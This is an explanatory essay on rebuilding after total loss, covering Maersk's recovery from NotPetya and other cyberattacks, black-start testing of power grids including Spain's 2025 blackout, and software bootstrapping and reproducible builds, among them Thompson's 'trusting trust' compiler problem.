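The malware, later called NotPetya, displayed a ransom demand but was designed to destroy data. It arrived in an update to MEDoc, a tax program that companies use in Ukraine. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a reconstruction from public sources, says that a server in Maersk's Ukrainian office downloaded the update on 22 June. Four days later an administrator logged on to that server, which let the malware steal credentials that worked across the company. The next day the malware spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes.

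Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, told a conference in 2019 that the NotPetya malware had destroyed 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of the company's 6,200 servers, and about 1,000 of its 1,200 applications, according to Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*. He guessed that stricter limits on administrators' accounts would have kept the damage to 400 or 500 machines.

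The malware did not infect Maersk's mainframes, Linux machines or central data storage, so the company could recover data from backups, Banks said in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017) that the chief executive, Søren Skou, had told investors that Maersk lost no data. The attack barely affected the group's energy businesses, according to Maersk's call with investors.

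The malware probably wiped out all the backups of only one Maersk system, the directory service, which holds the identities and permissions of everyone on the network, although the podcaster Jack Rhysider says it wiped out all of the company's backups. Andy Powell, Maersk's head of security, said the malware had destroyed almost all the online backups of the directory (in The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world's largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*). Maersk's other backups were hard to use at first because the index of their contents was on an infected server.

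### Why the directory came first

Most companies that run Windows use Microsoft's Active Directory as their directory service. It lists every user and computer and records what each may do. When an employee opens a file on a shared server, the server uses the directory to confirm who she is and whether she has permission. Without the directory, even a repaired server cannot identify her. Programs that use their own accounts to log on to other programs stop working too.

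Technicians can install an empty directory quickly, but filling it in correctly is much harder, because a large company adds accounts and permissions for years and nobody remembers them all. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cybersecurity agency, describes the relationships between users and systems in Active Directory as complex and opaque, and says organisations often overlook the hidden ones. The agency is worried about attackers, but a rebuild would also depend on these hidden relationships.

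Maersk kept its directory on more than 100 servers that backed one another up. The journalist Andy Greenberg, who investigated the attack, told Rhysider that this protected the company if one server failed, but nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. Maersk's staff phoned offices around the world and found one intact copy, on a server that a power cut had taken offline before the malware reached it.

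Greenberg says this server was in Ghana. The internet connection there was too slow to send the data, and the Ghanaian staff did not have visas for Britain, so they flew to Nigeria and handed the data to a colleague from London. Powell and Banks both say the server was in Lagos, Nigeria. The handover might explain why the accounts differ. In either case, Maersk's only copy survived because of a power cut.

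### How long the recovery took

The best-known account comes from Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, who told the World Economic Forum in 2018 that the company had installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days (iTnews' *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*). Banks gave a more detailed and much slower timetable in 2019 (Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*). Deloitte, a consultancy that helped with the recovery, says it took five weeks. *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack* (Smith, 2017) quotes a company statement from the time.

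| Time after the attack | What Maersk had recovered | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | An intact copy of the directory and a design for a new Windows installation | Banks, Infosecurity Magazine |
| 6 days | "Key applications" | Company statement, Smith |
| 9 days | The directory and 2,000 laptops | Banks, Infosecurity Magazine |
| 10 days | 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications | Snabe, iTnews |
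| 2 weeks | All global applications | Banks, Infosecurity Magazine |
| 4 weeks | All laptops | Banks, Infosecurity Magazine |
| 5 weeks | "Core IT capability", including more than 60,000 laptop installations | Deloitte |
| 3 months | The whole business | Banks, Infosecurity Magazine |

Snabe's figures cannot all be right. If Maersk had 2,000 laptops on the ninth day, it would have needed to set up 43,000 more on the tenth. Deloitte also says that its security team checked just over 1,200 new servers in ten days. Snabe may have combined the final totals with the ten days he said the company spent working by hand. The number of applications is also uncertain, because Maersk's representatives have given it as 1,200, 1,500 and 2,500.

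The other dates mostly fit together because they refer to different things. The directory took nine days, the company-wide applications two weeks, and the laptops and servers four or five weeks. Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* claims that Maersk rebuilt its "entire technology estate" in five weeks, but "core IT capability" is a safer description. Banks's figure of three months for full recovery dates from 2025 and may be less reliable than his earlier ones. By then he also put the cost at $700 million excluding lost revenue, whereas in 2019 he had spoken of $350 million in lost revenue.

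The missing directory delayed most of Maersk's recovery, but not all of it. Maersk was taking online bookings again on the Friday, three days after the attack, and had reopened its key applications by the following Monday, but it did not finish rebuilding the directory until several days after that. The booking system may have run on machines that survived, or it may have needed only part of the directory.

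Powell considered nine days "not good enough" and thought Maersk should aim to recover the directory within 24 hours. Setting a recovery time objective for each application would not have helped much, because applications that relied on the directory could not meet their targets until it was back.

### Moving containers by hand

Maersk's ships could still sail, but 17 of its port terminals had trouble with their cranes or gates. Lorries queued for miles outside because drivers could not get directions from the gate system. Skou said terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, although the Los Angeles terminal was closed from 27 June to 1 July. Staff used WhatsApp, Twitter and Post-it notes to keep goods moving. They could not look up what was in the containers, so they checked by hand, and they worried most about medicines that would spoil.

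Snabe said that Maersk handled 80% of its normal volume manually. Banks said that 95% of containers reached their destinations on time. Both figures could be right, since a company can carry less cargo and still deliver it on time, but neither has been independently confirmed.

Banks also said that port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork later. This helped the staff cope, and they might have managed less well if they had also had to fill in every customs form by hand.

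Before the attack, Maersk had a single plan for continuing business and restoring its computers, and the plan did not cover losing all its technology. Later, Banks split the plan in two, so that those responsible for continuing business had to assume they would have no computers. Snabe doubted that manual work could rescue the company again, because he expected shipping documents to become entirely digital and ships to become autonomous.

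### Norsk Hydro and the people who remembered

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, had to rely on manual work in its factories after a ransomware attack. The attack, on 19 March 2019, affected 22,000 computers at 170 sites in 40 countries, according to DNV's *Frontline Insights*. Hydro shut down its network and did not pay the ransom. Employees taped handwritten notes to the head office doors, warning colleagues not to turn on devices connected to the company network (BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*).

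Hydro lost less than Maersk in two important ways. Moody's notes that the industrial control systems and the cloud-based Microsoft Office servers were outside the part of the network the attackers had taken over. Hydro also had a backup system independent of its main IT platform, according to Havtil, the Norwegian industrial safety regulator. The new infrastructure still took weeks and months to build.

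Most factories could keep running because production was not directly connected to the platform. Workers still knew how to make the metal, but without the platform they had no customer lists or order books to show who had ordered it. In some plants, staff took old reference manuals out of filing cabinets and called in retired employees who remembered how to work without the computers.

Norsk Hydro says that its smelters, rolling mills, energy business, and bauxite and alumina operations produced nearly as much as usual, although the manual procedures took a lot of extra work. But output at its extrusion business, which presses aluminium into shapes for carmakers and builders, fell by half at first. Claims Journal (2019) reported that by 5 April most extrusion units were back to about 90% of normal, but the one making building systems had reached only about 75%.

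A week later, Hydro's production was close to normal, although the company still described full IT recovery as complex and time-consuming. People had to run the machines without their usual instructions. Running the factories that way is much better evidence of know-how than restoring a server.

However, calling in retired staff suggests that some current employees could not do the work alone. If the attack had come ten years later, fewer of those retirees would have been available. Hydro estimated that the attack cost it 650 to 750 million Norwegian kroner in 2019.

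### Why a key or a copy may not be enough

Microsoft managed to break NotPetya's encryption on one of Maersk's machines, but it took 22,000 hours of computing time. At that rate, 49,000 laptops would have required:

22,000 × 49,000 ≈ 1.08 billion hours of computing

On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted about 80% of the IT systems of Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive (HSE). Six days later they gave the HSE a far easier way to recover its files by supplying a working decryption key, although the Irish government said it had not paid them. Even with the key, the HSE took about four months, until 21 September, to recover 1,075 of its 1,087 applications, according to the consultancy PwC, which reviewed the attack for the HSE.

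A decryption key makes files readable again, but it does not remove the attackers or reveal which machines they have altered. The HSE had to clean and check its systems before it could trust them. It had not agreed beforehand which clinical systems to recover first, so staff had to decide during the emergency. PwC nevertheless thought recovery would probably have taken considerably longer without the key.

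After a ransomware attack in October 2023, the British Library still had safe copies of its digital collections, but the attackers had destroyed some of the servers it needed to run them. In a March 2024 report, the Library explained that it could not restore many of its older systems, because suppliers no longer supported some of them and others would not work on the new, more secure infrastructure.

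The Library put a searchable version of its main catalogue back online in January 2024, about 11 weeks after the attack, but many of its other services were still unavailable to readers. Where an old program could no longer run, staff had to replace it and move the data across. To do this, they needed to know everything the old program had done, including any tasks that nobody had written down.

### Three cases from 2025

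Marks and Spencer, a British retailer, discovered a cyberattack over the Easter weekend in April 2025. Its shops stayed open, but it took no online orders from 25 April until 10 June, and customers could not collect online orders from its shops again until August. Manual processes also led to extra waste and delivery costs in its food business. In November 2025 the company put the direct costs of the attack at about £136 million for the financial year, excluding lost sales and before an insurance payment of £100 million. One of its executives advised other companies to make sure they could operate with pen and paper.

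Jaguar Land Rover, a British carmaker, shut down its systems after a cyberattack at the end of August 2025. Unlike most of Hydro's plants, its factories stopped completely, and they began to restart only on 8 October. A modern car plant needs the right part to reach the right place on the assembly line every minute or so, and people could hardly organise that on paper.

The company recovered some of its business systems first, so that it could pay suppliers, distribute spare parts and register cars it had already built. This was sensible, because small suppliers were running out of money while production was stopped. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent British body, estimated that the attack cost the UK economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The estimate came from a model, not from adding up audited losses.

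On 26 September 2025 a battery caught fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon. Because the systems were lost to a fire, the government did not have to worry about restoring malware along with its data. Officials first announced that 647 systems had stopped working. Two weeks later they raised the number to 709, after recovering the software that tracked the systems. Until then they had relied partly on staff's memory to work out what was lost.

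By mid-November the government had restored all but 16 of the 709 systems, and it planned to move those to another data centre. But the fire destroyed 858 terabytes of data on G-Drive, an online storage service where about 125,000 officials kept their work files, and the government had no outside backup. Some officials could find copies on their own computers or in emails, but even skilled technicians could not recreate the remaining files.

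### What set the pace

Maersk restored its directory first because other systems needed it, and most recoveries follow a similar order. Staff need electricity, a network and clean machines, then the directory, then databases and the software that passes messages between programs, and finally the applications that employees use. Dependencies can also be circular. For example, Maersk's telephones ran over its network, and employees' mobile phones got their contact lists from its email system, so the people who had to repair the network could not easily call one another. Banks had sent his assistant to write down telephone numbers on paper.

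Working out the order in which to rebuild systems requires understanding how an organisation's systems fit together. Staff at Maersk and Jaguar Land Rover showed some of this understanding when they decided what to rebuild first. Maersk also needed expertise to design a new, more secure Windows installation within three days, but any good team of Windows engineers could have done that without knowing much about the company.

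Restoring the directory showed much less. Banks estimated that the copy from Lagos saved up to four weeks. If he was right, the directory would have taken as long as:

9 + 28 = 37 days

Nobody knows whether Maersk's staff could have recreated it in that time, because they did not have to try. Irish staff had a decryption key, so they did not find out whether they could manage without one either.

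Most of the work of restoring Maersk's laptops was repetitive. Technicians prepared the new Windows installation once, and then sales and support staff learned to put it on one machine after another. At first the company could not buy enough USB sticks. The effort was impressive, but repeating the installation on 49,000 laptops took hardly any more knowledge than doing it once.

Much of that labour came from other companies, some of it paid for and some given out of goodwill. Deloitte says its team grew to more than 130 people, while Banks remembers 10,000 from Deloitte and IBM together, though he may have been counting everyone who helped in local offices. Companies that had escaped the attack also lent Maersk engineers. Hydro asked for Microsoft's help within hours, according to Microsoft's *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (2019). Outsiders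 can help quickly with widely used products such as Windows, but they are much less useful with a system that only a few employees have ever understood. They may also be unavailable if thousands of companies need them on the same day.

The length of an outage is a poor measure of what staff know. Maersk recovered its main applications in two weeks, with a lot of help and a copy of essential data that had survived by chance. The British Library took much longer, partly because its old software could not run on new systems.

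## How do power grids test that they could restart from nothing?

After a total blackout, a power company has to recover without electricity, which Maersk's technicians had while they rebuilt the company's computers. Most power stations cannot start unless the grid supplies electricity for their pumps, fans and control systems, so engineers plan for a black start, in which they restart a grid with no electricity from outside it.

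A blackout usually leaves the lines and power stations standing, but operators have to restart and reconnect them in the right order, and a mistake can shut down the parts they have already recovered. Few operators ever do this for real. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, says on its page *28 April 2025 Blackout* that the collapse in Spain and Portugal that day was the most severe on the European system in over 20 years.

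### From one power station to a whole grid

A black start begins with a generating unit that can start by itself. Hydroelectric plants are well suited to this because a battery or a small diesel generator can supply the little power they need to open the water gates. Some gas turbines can also start this way.

Operators then use the unit to energise a line to a larger power station, along a route called a cranking path. They first open switches along the route so that the small unit does not have to supply a whole region at once. A long line that carries little power tends to push the voltage up, so operators also need equipment or customers' demand to hold it down.

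The larger station uses the power to run its pumps and fans and start its own generators. Operators add customers in small blocks and wait for the frequency and voltage to settle after each one. The generators, lines and customers now form an island, a small grid that runs independently.

Other islands may be growing elsewhere. To join two of them, operators have to match the voltage and frequency on both sides and close the switch when the alternating currents are in step. Otherwise a sudden surge could damage equipment or shut down both islands.

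Under the North American rules, a black start is over when operators no longer have to choose which customers to reconnect next based on what will keep the frequency or voltage steady.

### Why the blocks have to be small

A grid's frequency depends on how fast its generators spin. In Europe it is normally 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles a second. When customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. A device called a governor then lets more water, steam or gas into the turbine.

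Engineers describe the governor's response by its droop. With a droop of 5%, the frequency settles 5% lower when the unit goes from no load to full load. For smaller additions the fall is proportional:

fall in frequency = droop × normal frequency × added load ÷ capacity of the unit

Suppose a 100 MW unit running alone takes on a block of 5 MW:

0.05 × 50 × 5 ÷ 100 = 0.125 Hz

The frequency settles at 49.875 Hz. The operators can then raise the unit's power setting to bring the frequency back to 50 Hz before they add the next block.

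When operators reconnect a block of customers, they may get more demand than they expected. Refrigerators and electric heaters normally switch on and off at different times, but after a long outage most of them need to run at once. If the block draws 10 MW instead of 5 MW, the frequency falls by 0.25 Hz. A block of 40 MW would lower it by 1 Hz, to 49 Hz, where Spain's automatic protection starts disconnecting customers.

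The momentary dip is larger than these figures suggest, because the governor needs time to act. Until it does, the extra power comes from the energy of the spinning machine. If that energy could supply the unit's full output for four seconds, a 5 MW block makes the frequency fall at first by:

5 × 50 ÷ (2 × 4 × 100) ≈ 0.31 Hz per second

At that rate the frequency passes its eventual resting level in 0.4 seconds. A hydroelectric turbine cannot respond fully that quickly, because it has to speed up a heavy column of water. The frequency therefore overshoots and then recovers.

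All this gets easier as the island grows. If ten identical units share the 5 MW block, the frequency settles only 0.0125 Hz lower.

### What the North American rules require

Power companies are among the few organisations that have to satisfy a regulator that they could restart from nothing. This is partly because a blackout harms everyone connected to the grid, and partly because no company can restart the grid alone. One may own the dam, another the line, and a third the next power station. A blackout in 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and two years later the US Congress provided for mandatory reliability standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States.

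The main standard for black starts is EOP-005, NERC's *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources*. The third version, which British Columbia adopted in 2020, sets these minimum requirements:

| Task | How often | What is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Start each black start unit without the grid | Once every three calendar years | An actual start, or staying energised after separation if the unit is designed for that |
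| Energise a bus, the conductor in a substation that lines connect to | Once every three calendar years | Doing it, or, if that is not possible, confirming that the unit could |
| Verify that the restoration plan works | Once every five years | Analysis of real events, computer simulation or testing |
| Train control-room operators in restoration | Every year | A programme that includes priorities, cranking paths and joining islands |
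| Train the staff who start black start units, and field staff with unusual switching tasks | Two hours every two calendar years | A record of the training |

The plan must also be available in the main and backup control rooms. If an unplanned permanent change to the main grid affects the company's ability to carry out the plan, the company has 90 days to submit a revision. The owner of a black start unit must report any relevant change in the unit's capabilities within 24 hours.

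A second standard, EOP-006, covers reliability coordinators, the organisations that oversee the grid across a wide region. NERC's *System Restoration Coordination* requires each coordinator to prepare a restoration plan for its whole area and hold two restoration drills, exercises or simulations a year.

These rules are stricter than any Maersk faced, but they allow longer gaps between tests than they seem to. "Every three calendar years" allows a company to test a unit in January 2021 and again in December 2024, almost four years later. Even if a unit has started in every test, it has usually been tested too few times to prove that it is reliable.

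### The part that operators rarely test

A company can meet the requirements in the table without ever sending power down a cranking path. It has to start the unit, but it can verify the rest of the plan by computer simulation. If it cannot energise a bus during the test, NERC accepts a check that the relay for closing the circuit breaker works. That check shows that the breaker would close, but not that the unit could hold the voltage steady on a long line or start the pumps at the next power station.

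The company has good reasons to stop there. The line is normally in use, so the company would have to take it out of service and supply its customers by another route. A failed test could damage a transformer. To test whether it could pick up real demand, the company would have to black out some customers on purpose, and it could not be sure of reconnecting them quickly.

Staff from FERC and NERC carried out a series of joint studies with volunteer companies. In 2016 they reported that most of the restoration plans they reviewed, from nine organisations, were thorough and highly detailed. The following year they studied what would happen if operators also lost the computer systems they use to monitor and control the grid. The companies expected to be able to restore power, but more slowly and with more staff in the field.

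The third study, in 2018, dealt with the supply of black start units. Some companies had lost units as old power stations closed, although all of them said they still had enough. A few had gone beyond the required tests and used a black start unit to energise the next generator on the path. These tests led them to change their restoration plans, which is good evidence that the simulations had missed something. The companies were volunteers, so they may have been better prepared than the rest of the industry.

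### Texas, February 2021

A severe freeze brought the Texas grid close to a total blackout in the early hours of 15 February 2021. Power stations failed while demand for heating was very high, and the grid's frequency fell. The grid's operator, ERCOT, later said it had been 4 minutes and 37 seconds from losing the whole system. ERCOT prevented a total blackout by cutting power to millions of people.

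If the grid had collapsed, ERCOT would have depended on 28 black start units. More than half of them broke down, lost output or failed to start during the freeze, according to the joint inquiry by FERC and NERC. They did not all fail at once, and nobody had to attempt a black start, so it is impossible to know whether ERCOT would have had enough working units.

The cold that threatened the grid was also disabling the units meant to restart it, because equipment froze and some units could not get enough gas. The power cuts reduced the gas supply further by stopping some of the wells and compressors that run on electricity. EOP-005 specifies what a unit must do in a test but not the weather or the state of the fuel supply, so a unit could pass on a mild day with normal gas pressure and still fail in the emergency most likely to require it.

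### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, rising voltage caused power stations in Spain to disconnect, which pushed the voltage higher and disconnected more of them. The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within 90 seconds. Operators then had to carry out the kind of restoration they had planned.

Spain's plan divided the country into seven zones and relied on hydroelectric plants that could start without power from the grid, but operators also got help from neighbouring countries. According to the Spanish government's timetable, France was supplying voltage to the Basque Country by 12:44, and Morocco to the south by 13:04. The first Spanish customers got power back at 13:07, when operators connected 31 MW of demand at Irun, on the French border.

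At 14:34 the Moroccan supply tripped, and operators had to restart the southern island. By 14:46 every nuclear power station had outside electricity for its essential equipment. The first large steam or gas unit joined the grid at 15:14. Operators began to join the islands in the late afternoon, and at 18:36 they sent power across the border to Portugal.

About half of Spain's demand was back late that evening. Every substation on the transmission grid had power again by 04:00, according to the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025). By 07:00, about 18 and a half hours after the collapse, the operator had restored 99.95% of demand.

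The black starts themselves went much less well. ENTSO-E's panel of 49 experts published its final report in March 2026, and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the findings. Attempts to restart from local power stations failed in Galicia, East Asturias, Cantabria, Levante, Toledo and Andalusia, so operators had to re-energise these regions from neighbouring ones. Some black start units were difficult to start. Some islands that did start were unstable because operators could not control the wind and solar plants connected to them.

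The Spanish government nevertheless lists Galicia and Asturias-Cantabria among the islands that started from hydroelectric plants. These accounts are compatible if an island started and then collapsed, or if a later attempt worked. The trade publication Power Peak Digest reports failed first attempts and eight working black start islands in Spain by 15:30.

Spain's recovery is therefore good evidence that its operators could build up islands, join them and bring back the rest of the country, but much weaker evidence that they could have done so without help from neighbouring grids. The Spanish government calls the links with France and Morocco fundamental to the speed of the recovery. These links supplied the first islands in Catalonia, the Basque Country and Andalusia, which then powered the equipment that gas-fired stations needed to start.

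The panel also found that telephones failed at power stations and local distribution companies, although the transmission operators' telephones kept working. These organisations need to talk to one another during restoration, because a distribution company that connects too many customers too soon can bring down the island. Maersk's staff had the same difficulty when their telephones failed along with the network. A single faulty switch could also delay restoration. Operators tried to reconnect one of the main lines between Galicia and Portugal at 21:39, but they could not close a circuit breaker and did not get the line working until 02:37.

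Small solar installations created a newer problem because operators could not see what many of them were producing or control when they reconnected. If operators energise a line with many solar panels, the panels may start generating and upset the balance of supply and demand in a small island. Households add panels a few at a time, so a restoration plan can go out of date even though no single change seems large enough to require a new one.

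The panel recommended realistic tests of black starts and island operation every three years. The tests should include different ways of running the generators and particular kinds of demand, such as pumps and batteries. Transmission operators, distribution companies and major grid users should also train together at least every three years, and they need voice communications that work for 24 hours without the public telephone network. Digital Substation, another trade publication, adds that the panel wanted plants retested after any significant change to their voltage regulators or protection equipment.

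An EU regulation from 2017 already required power stations that provide a black start service to test it at least every three years, so the important part of the panel's recommendation is that the tests be "realistic". The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone follows them.

### Britain's deadline

The British government has instead set targets for how quickly power must be restored. By 31 December 2026, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) must be able to restore 60% of demand in each of seven regions within 24 hours of a national blackout, and all demand within five days. Because the 24-hour target applies to each region, NESO cannot meet it by restoring London quickly and leaving Scotland until later. NESO's *Assurance Framework 2025–26* (2024) explains how it intends to show that it can meet both targets.

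Spain's recovery in 2025 would have easily met both national targets. But Spain could draw power from its neighbours through alternating-current lines, while Great Britain's links to other countries are all direct-current cables. Some newer cables can energise a dead grid, but older designs need a working grid at both ends.

The standard requires NESO to have the necessary capability and arrangements in place. NESO has to combine models, tests of individual plants, and assurances from other companies because nobody will black out the country to test them. For example, NESO's *Assurance Framework 2026–27* asks network companies whether they are confident that they could supply the first block of demand within two and a half hours of a national outage being declared, and what might prevent this. The answers may reveal problems that the companies know about, but a company that has never energised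 the route it would use can only estimate how long that would take.

Power stations without a restoration contract also have duties, and NESO's assurance activities for them include a test of how quickly a generating unit can reconnect to the grid. The test matters because a few black start units can restart only a small part of the system, and ordinary power stations have to supply most of the electricity.

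Britain has also tried parts of a restart on real equipment. In the early 2020s, engineers on the Distributed ReStart project used small local power sources in Scotland, including hydroelectric plants, a biomass power station and a battery, to energise isolated sections of the network. These trials went further than a routine generator test because real lines and transformers also had to work. They did not show that a small power source could restore power to a town full of cold homes, or that several companies could coordinate dozens of such restarts on the same day.

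Some of the detailed rules will miss the deadline. NESO's *GC0186* is a proposed change to the Grid Code, the technical rules for companies connected to the British transmission system. It would introduce regional restoration plans, address whether network operators can switch equipment fast enough, and clarify the testing requirements. Under the timetable agreed in July 2026, NESO will send the final version to Ofgem, the energy regulator, in late spring 2027, several months after the standard takes effect.

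## Can software be rebuilt from a starting point that people can inspect?

A power grid can restart from one generator that needs no outside electricity. Software also needs a starting point, usually a large set of ready-made programs that nobody can read. Programmers write readable source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary, the machine instructions that a processor runs. The compiler is also a program and must be compiled, usually by an earlier version of itself.

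### Why the source code is not enough

*On Ken Thompson's "Reflections on Trusting Trust"* (2020) describes how developers get into this position. They write the first compiler for a new language in an existing language. Then they write another compiler in the new language and compile it with the first. From then on, each version compiles the next, and they no longer need the first compiler.

Suppose a company keeps the complete source of its compiler but loses every binary. It cannot compile the source, because it needs the lost compiler to do so. It would have to find another compiler for the same language, write a simple one, or recover the original compiler and build the later versions in order.

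A compiler's source can also leave out information that the compiler needs. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, gives a harmless example. In C, programmers write the vertical tab character as `\v`, and computers store it as the number 11. The first compiler to support `\v` needs that number in its source. Once that compiler has been built, programmers can replace the number in the source with `\v`, because the existing binary will translate `\v` into 11. After that, the number appears nowhere in the source, although every later compiler depends on it.

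Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed that an attacker could hide something harmful in the same way. The attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret way in whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, and adds both alterations whenever it compiles a new compiler. The attacker can then delete the alterations from the source, because the binary passes them on. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," in a passage reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015). He thought the problem would be even harder to detect at lower levels, such as the microcode inside a processor.

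Thompson had built such a compiler. According to David A. Wheeler's page *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mistake made it grow by one byte each time somebody recompiled it. Its users noticed the growth and experimented until they broke the part that copied itself, but Thompson was not sure they ever realised what was going on.

### From 357 bytes to a C compiler

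Linux distributions, which are collections of programs that make up an operating system, usually start from about 250 megabytes of ready-made compilers and basic tools. GNU Guix, a project that builds a distribution from source, calls inspecting them "next to impossible". In 2023 Guix adopted a method that builds its tools up from a 357-byte program, which is small enough for people to inspect. It announced this process, called bootstrapping, in *The Full-Source Bootstrap*.

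The 357-byte program, hex0, reads a text file containing pairs of hexadecimal digits, writes each pair as one byte, and ignores comments. For example, one line of its own source contains the digits 58 and a comment explaining that this instruction gets the number of arguments. The source therefore lists exactly the bytes in the binary, with explanations, and someone who knows the processor's instructions can check them all by hand. For this reason, Guix counts the binary itself as source.

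Hex0 then builds a slightly more capable program, which helps to build the next. These are the main steps on ordinary PC processors:

| Program | What it adds |
|---|---|
| hex0 | Turns hexadecimal digits into bytes |
| hex1 | One-letter labels for places in a program, so people need not calculate the length of each jump |
| hex2 | Longer labels and fixed memory addresses |
| M0 | Names for instructions, which gives a simple assembly language |
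| cc_x86 | A compiler for a small part of C |
| M2-Planet | A compiler for a larger part of C |
| GNU Mes | An interpreter for the language Scheme, and a fuller C compiler in Scheme |
| TinyCC | A small, fast C compiler that can handle much more real software |
| GCC 2.95.3 | An old version of the standard Linux compiler, with an old C library and tools |
| GCC 4.9.4 | A much newer version, which Guix uses to build the rest of the system |

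No step has to be very large, because each tool only has to be good enough to build the next one. The Mes interpreter, for example, is about 5,000 lines of simple C, which M2-Planet can compile. The interpreter then runs a C compiler written in Scheme, a language M2-Planet can't compile. More than 22,000 packages ultimately depend on the 357-byte program.

### What stays outside the test

The name "full-source bootstrap" slightly overstates what Guix achieved, because Guix still used Guile, a prebuilt program of about 25 megabytes, to run the first build steps. That is a tenth of the size of the old binaries but about 70,000 times the size of hex0. A tampered copy of Guile could change the result of any step it ran. When the developers announced the bootstrap, they were working on ways to remove Guile.

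The bootstrap also needs a working Linux kernel, the part of the operating system that loads programs and reads files. The kernel depends on the computer's firmware and processor, and Guix checks none of the three. A team that had lost all its software would need to obtain a computer running Linux before it could carry out this bootstrap.

Checking the hardware would be much harder. Anyone can compare two files byte by byte, but Wheeler says it is difficult even to define a useful test of whether two chips are the same. Chip designs increasingly include other companies' components, whose contents the designers are not legally allowed to know. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan demonstrated a sabotaged processor, and a single employee at a chip factory could carry out the same sabotage.

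### Hard and missing paths

A bootstrap path can disappear when developers improve their software. In 2013 GCC began to require a C++ compiler, and GCC is itself the usual C++ compiler on Linux. Five years later the GNU C library began to require Python, although the standard Python interpreter needs a C library to run. Bootstrappers get around such loops by building older versions with fewer dependencies, then using them to build newer ones.

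That did not work for RISC-V, a relatively new processor design. GCC 2.95.3 is too old to support it, and according to GNU Guix, the first GCC version with RISC-V support already needed C++. Ekaitz Zarraga therefore added RISC-V support to GCC 4.6.5, an intermediate version, while other developers improved the Mes compiler so it could build that version.

Newer languages have the same difficulty. Developers normally build each version of the Rust compiler with the version before it. Bootstrappers can skip the earliest versions by using mrustc, a separate Rust compiler written in C++, but they still have to build the versions between the one it can compile and the one they want.

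Sometimes a distribution could build a program from source but uses a binary instead. *Reproducing the NixOS Minimal ISO* (Engelen, December 2025) describes rebuilding the small installer of NixOS, another Linux distribution. Engelen started from a 2020 copy of NixOS and used almost none of the project's ready-made packages, but the compiler for the Go language still came as a binary from Go's developers. Early Go compilers were written in C, so NixOS could build Go from source, but someone would have to maintain a chain of old versions just for this purpose.

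### Building the same program twice

Bootstrapping shows that people can make a program from its source, but not that the result is the same program everyone already uses. People can check this if the build is reproducible, meaning that anyone who compiles the same source in the same specified environment gets a bit-for-bit identical program.

Many builds fail this test for trivial reasons. A program may contain the time it was compiled or the name of the folder it was compiled in. These are the most common causes in Debian, a large Linux distribution, according to *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026). Two computers may also list the source files in different orders, which changes the order of the parts in the finished program. Developers can prevent these differences by setting a fixed date, sorting the files and always building in the same folder. Training an AI model is much harder to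 repeat exactly.

In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) searched automatically for causes of differences between builds in Nixpkgs, the software collection behind NixOS. They ran 709,816 builds from 17 versions of the collection and compared the results with the originals. Among about 86,000 packages that differed, 14.8% contained a build date. Unique build numbers and settings from the builder's computer each appeared in 2.2%. With all their checks combined, they found a cause for only 19.7% of the differing packages.

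The published rates depend on the kind of test. Levsen reports results from a service that repeats Debian's own builds as closely as possible. The Reproducible Builds project, which develops tools for this work, also runs tests that deliberately vary the build conditions. All the Debian figures below are for ordinary 64-bit PC processors.

| Collection | When tested | Identical | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
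| Debian trixie, repeating the original build | May 2026 | 95.6% | Levsen |
| Debian forky (the next release), repeating the original build | May 2026 | 97.2% | Levsen |
| Debian forky, varying the conditions | October 2025 | 96.3% | Reproducible Builds |
| Debian forky, varying the conditions | June 2026 | 95.4% | Reproducible Builds |
| Nixpkgs, version of April 2023 | 2024 | 91% | Malka and colleagues |

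Debian has started to enforce reproducibility. In May 2026, *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026) announced that software would block new packages that nobody could reproduce, and packages that had stopped being reproducible, from the next release, though the team would consider exceptions. Nixpkgs has no comparable recent figure. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) still cites the earlier study and describes a system that would let many volunteers report their builds.

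Other collections do much worse. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), a study of 12,180 popular Python package releases found that only 15.4% of one automatic tool's rebuilds, and 19.1% of another's, were identical to the published files.

A build that works today may also fail in a few years. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, tried to rebuild 18,904 versions of Android apps that had all passed a reproducibility test when they came out. They could rebuild 83%, and 94% of those were still identical. The share that passed both tests was therefore:

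0.83 × 0.94 ≈ 78%

Missing dependencies, the other software an app needs, caused 76% of the failed rebuilds. The apps' own source code had survived.

In Nixpkgs, by contrast, Malka and colleagues could rebuild more than 99% of packages, including some from 2017. But they took the source and tools for each package from the project's own archive, so a missing download could not stop a build. They did not test how many packages they could rebuild without the archive. An organisation that wants to rebuild its software in ten years should therefore save everything the build uses, including software that anyone can download today.

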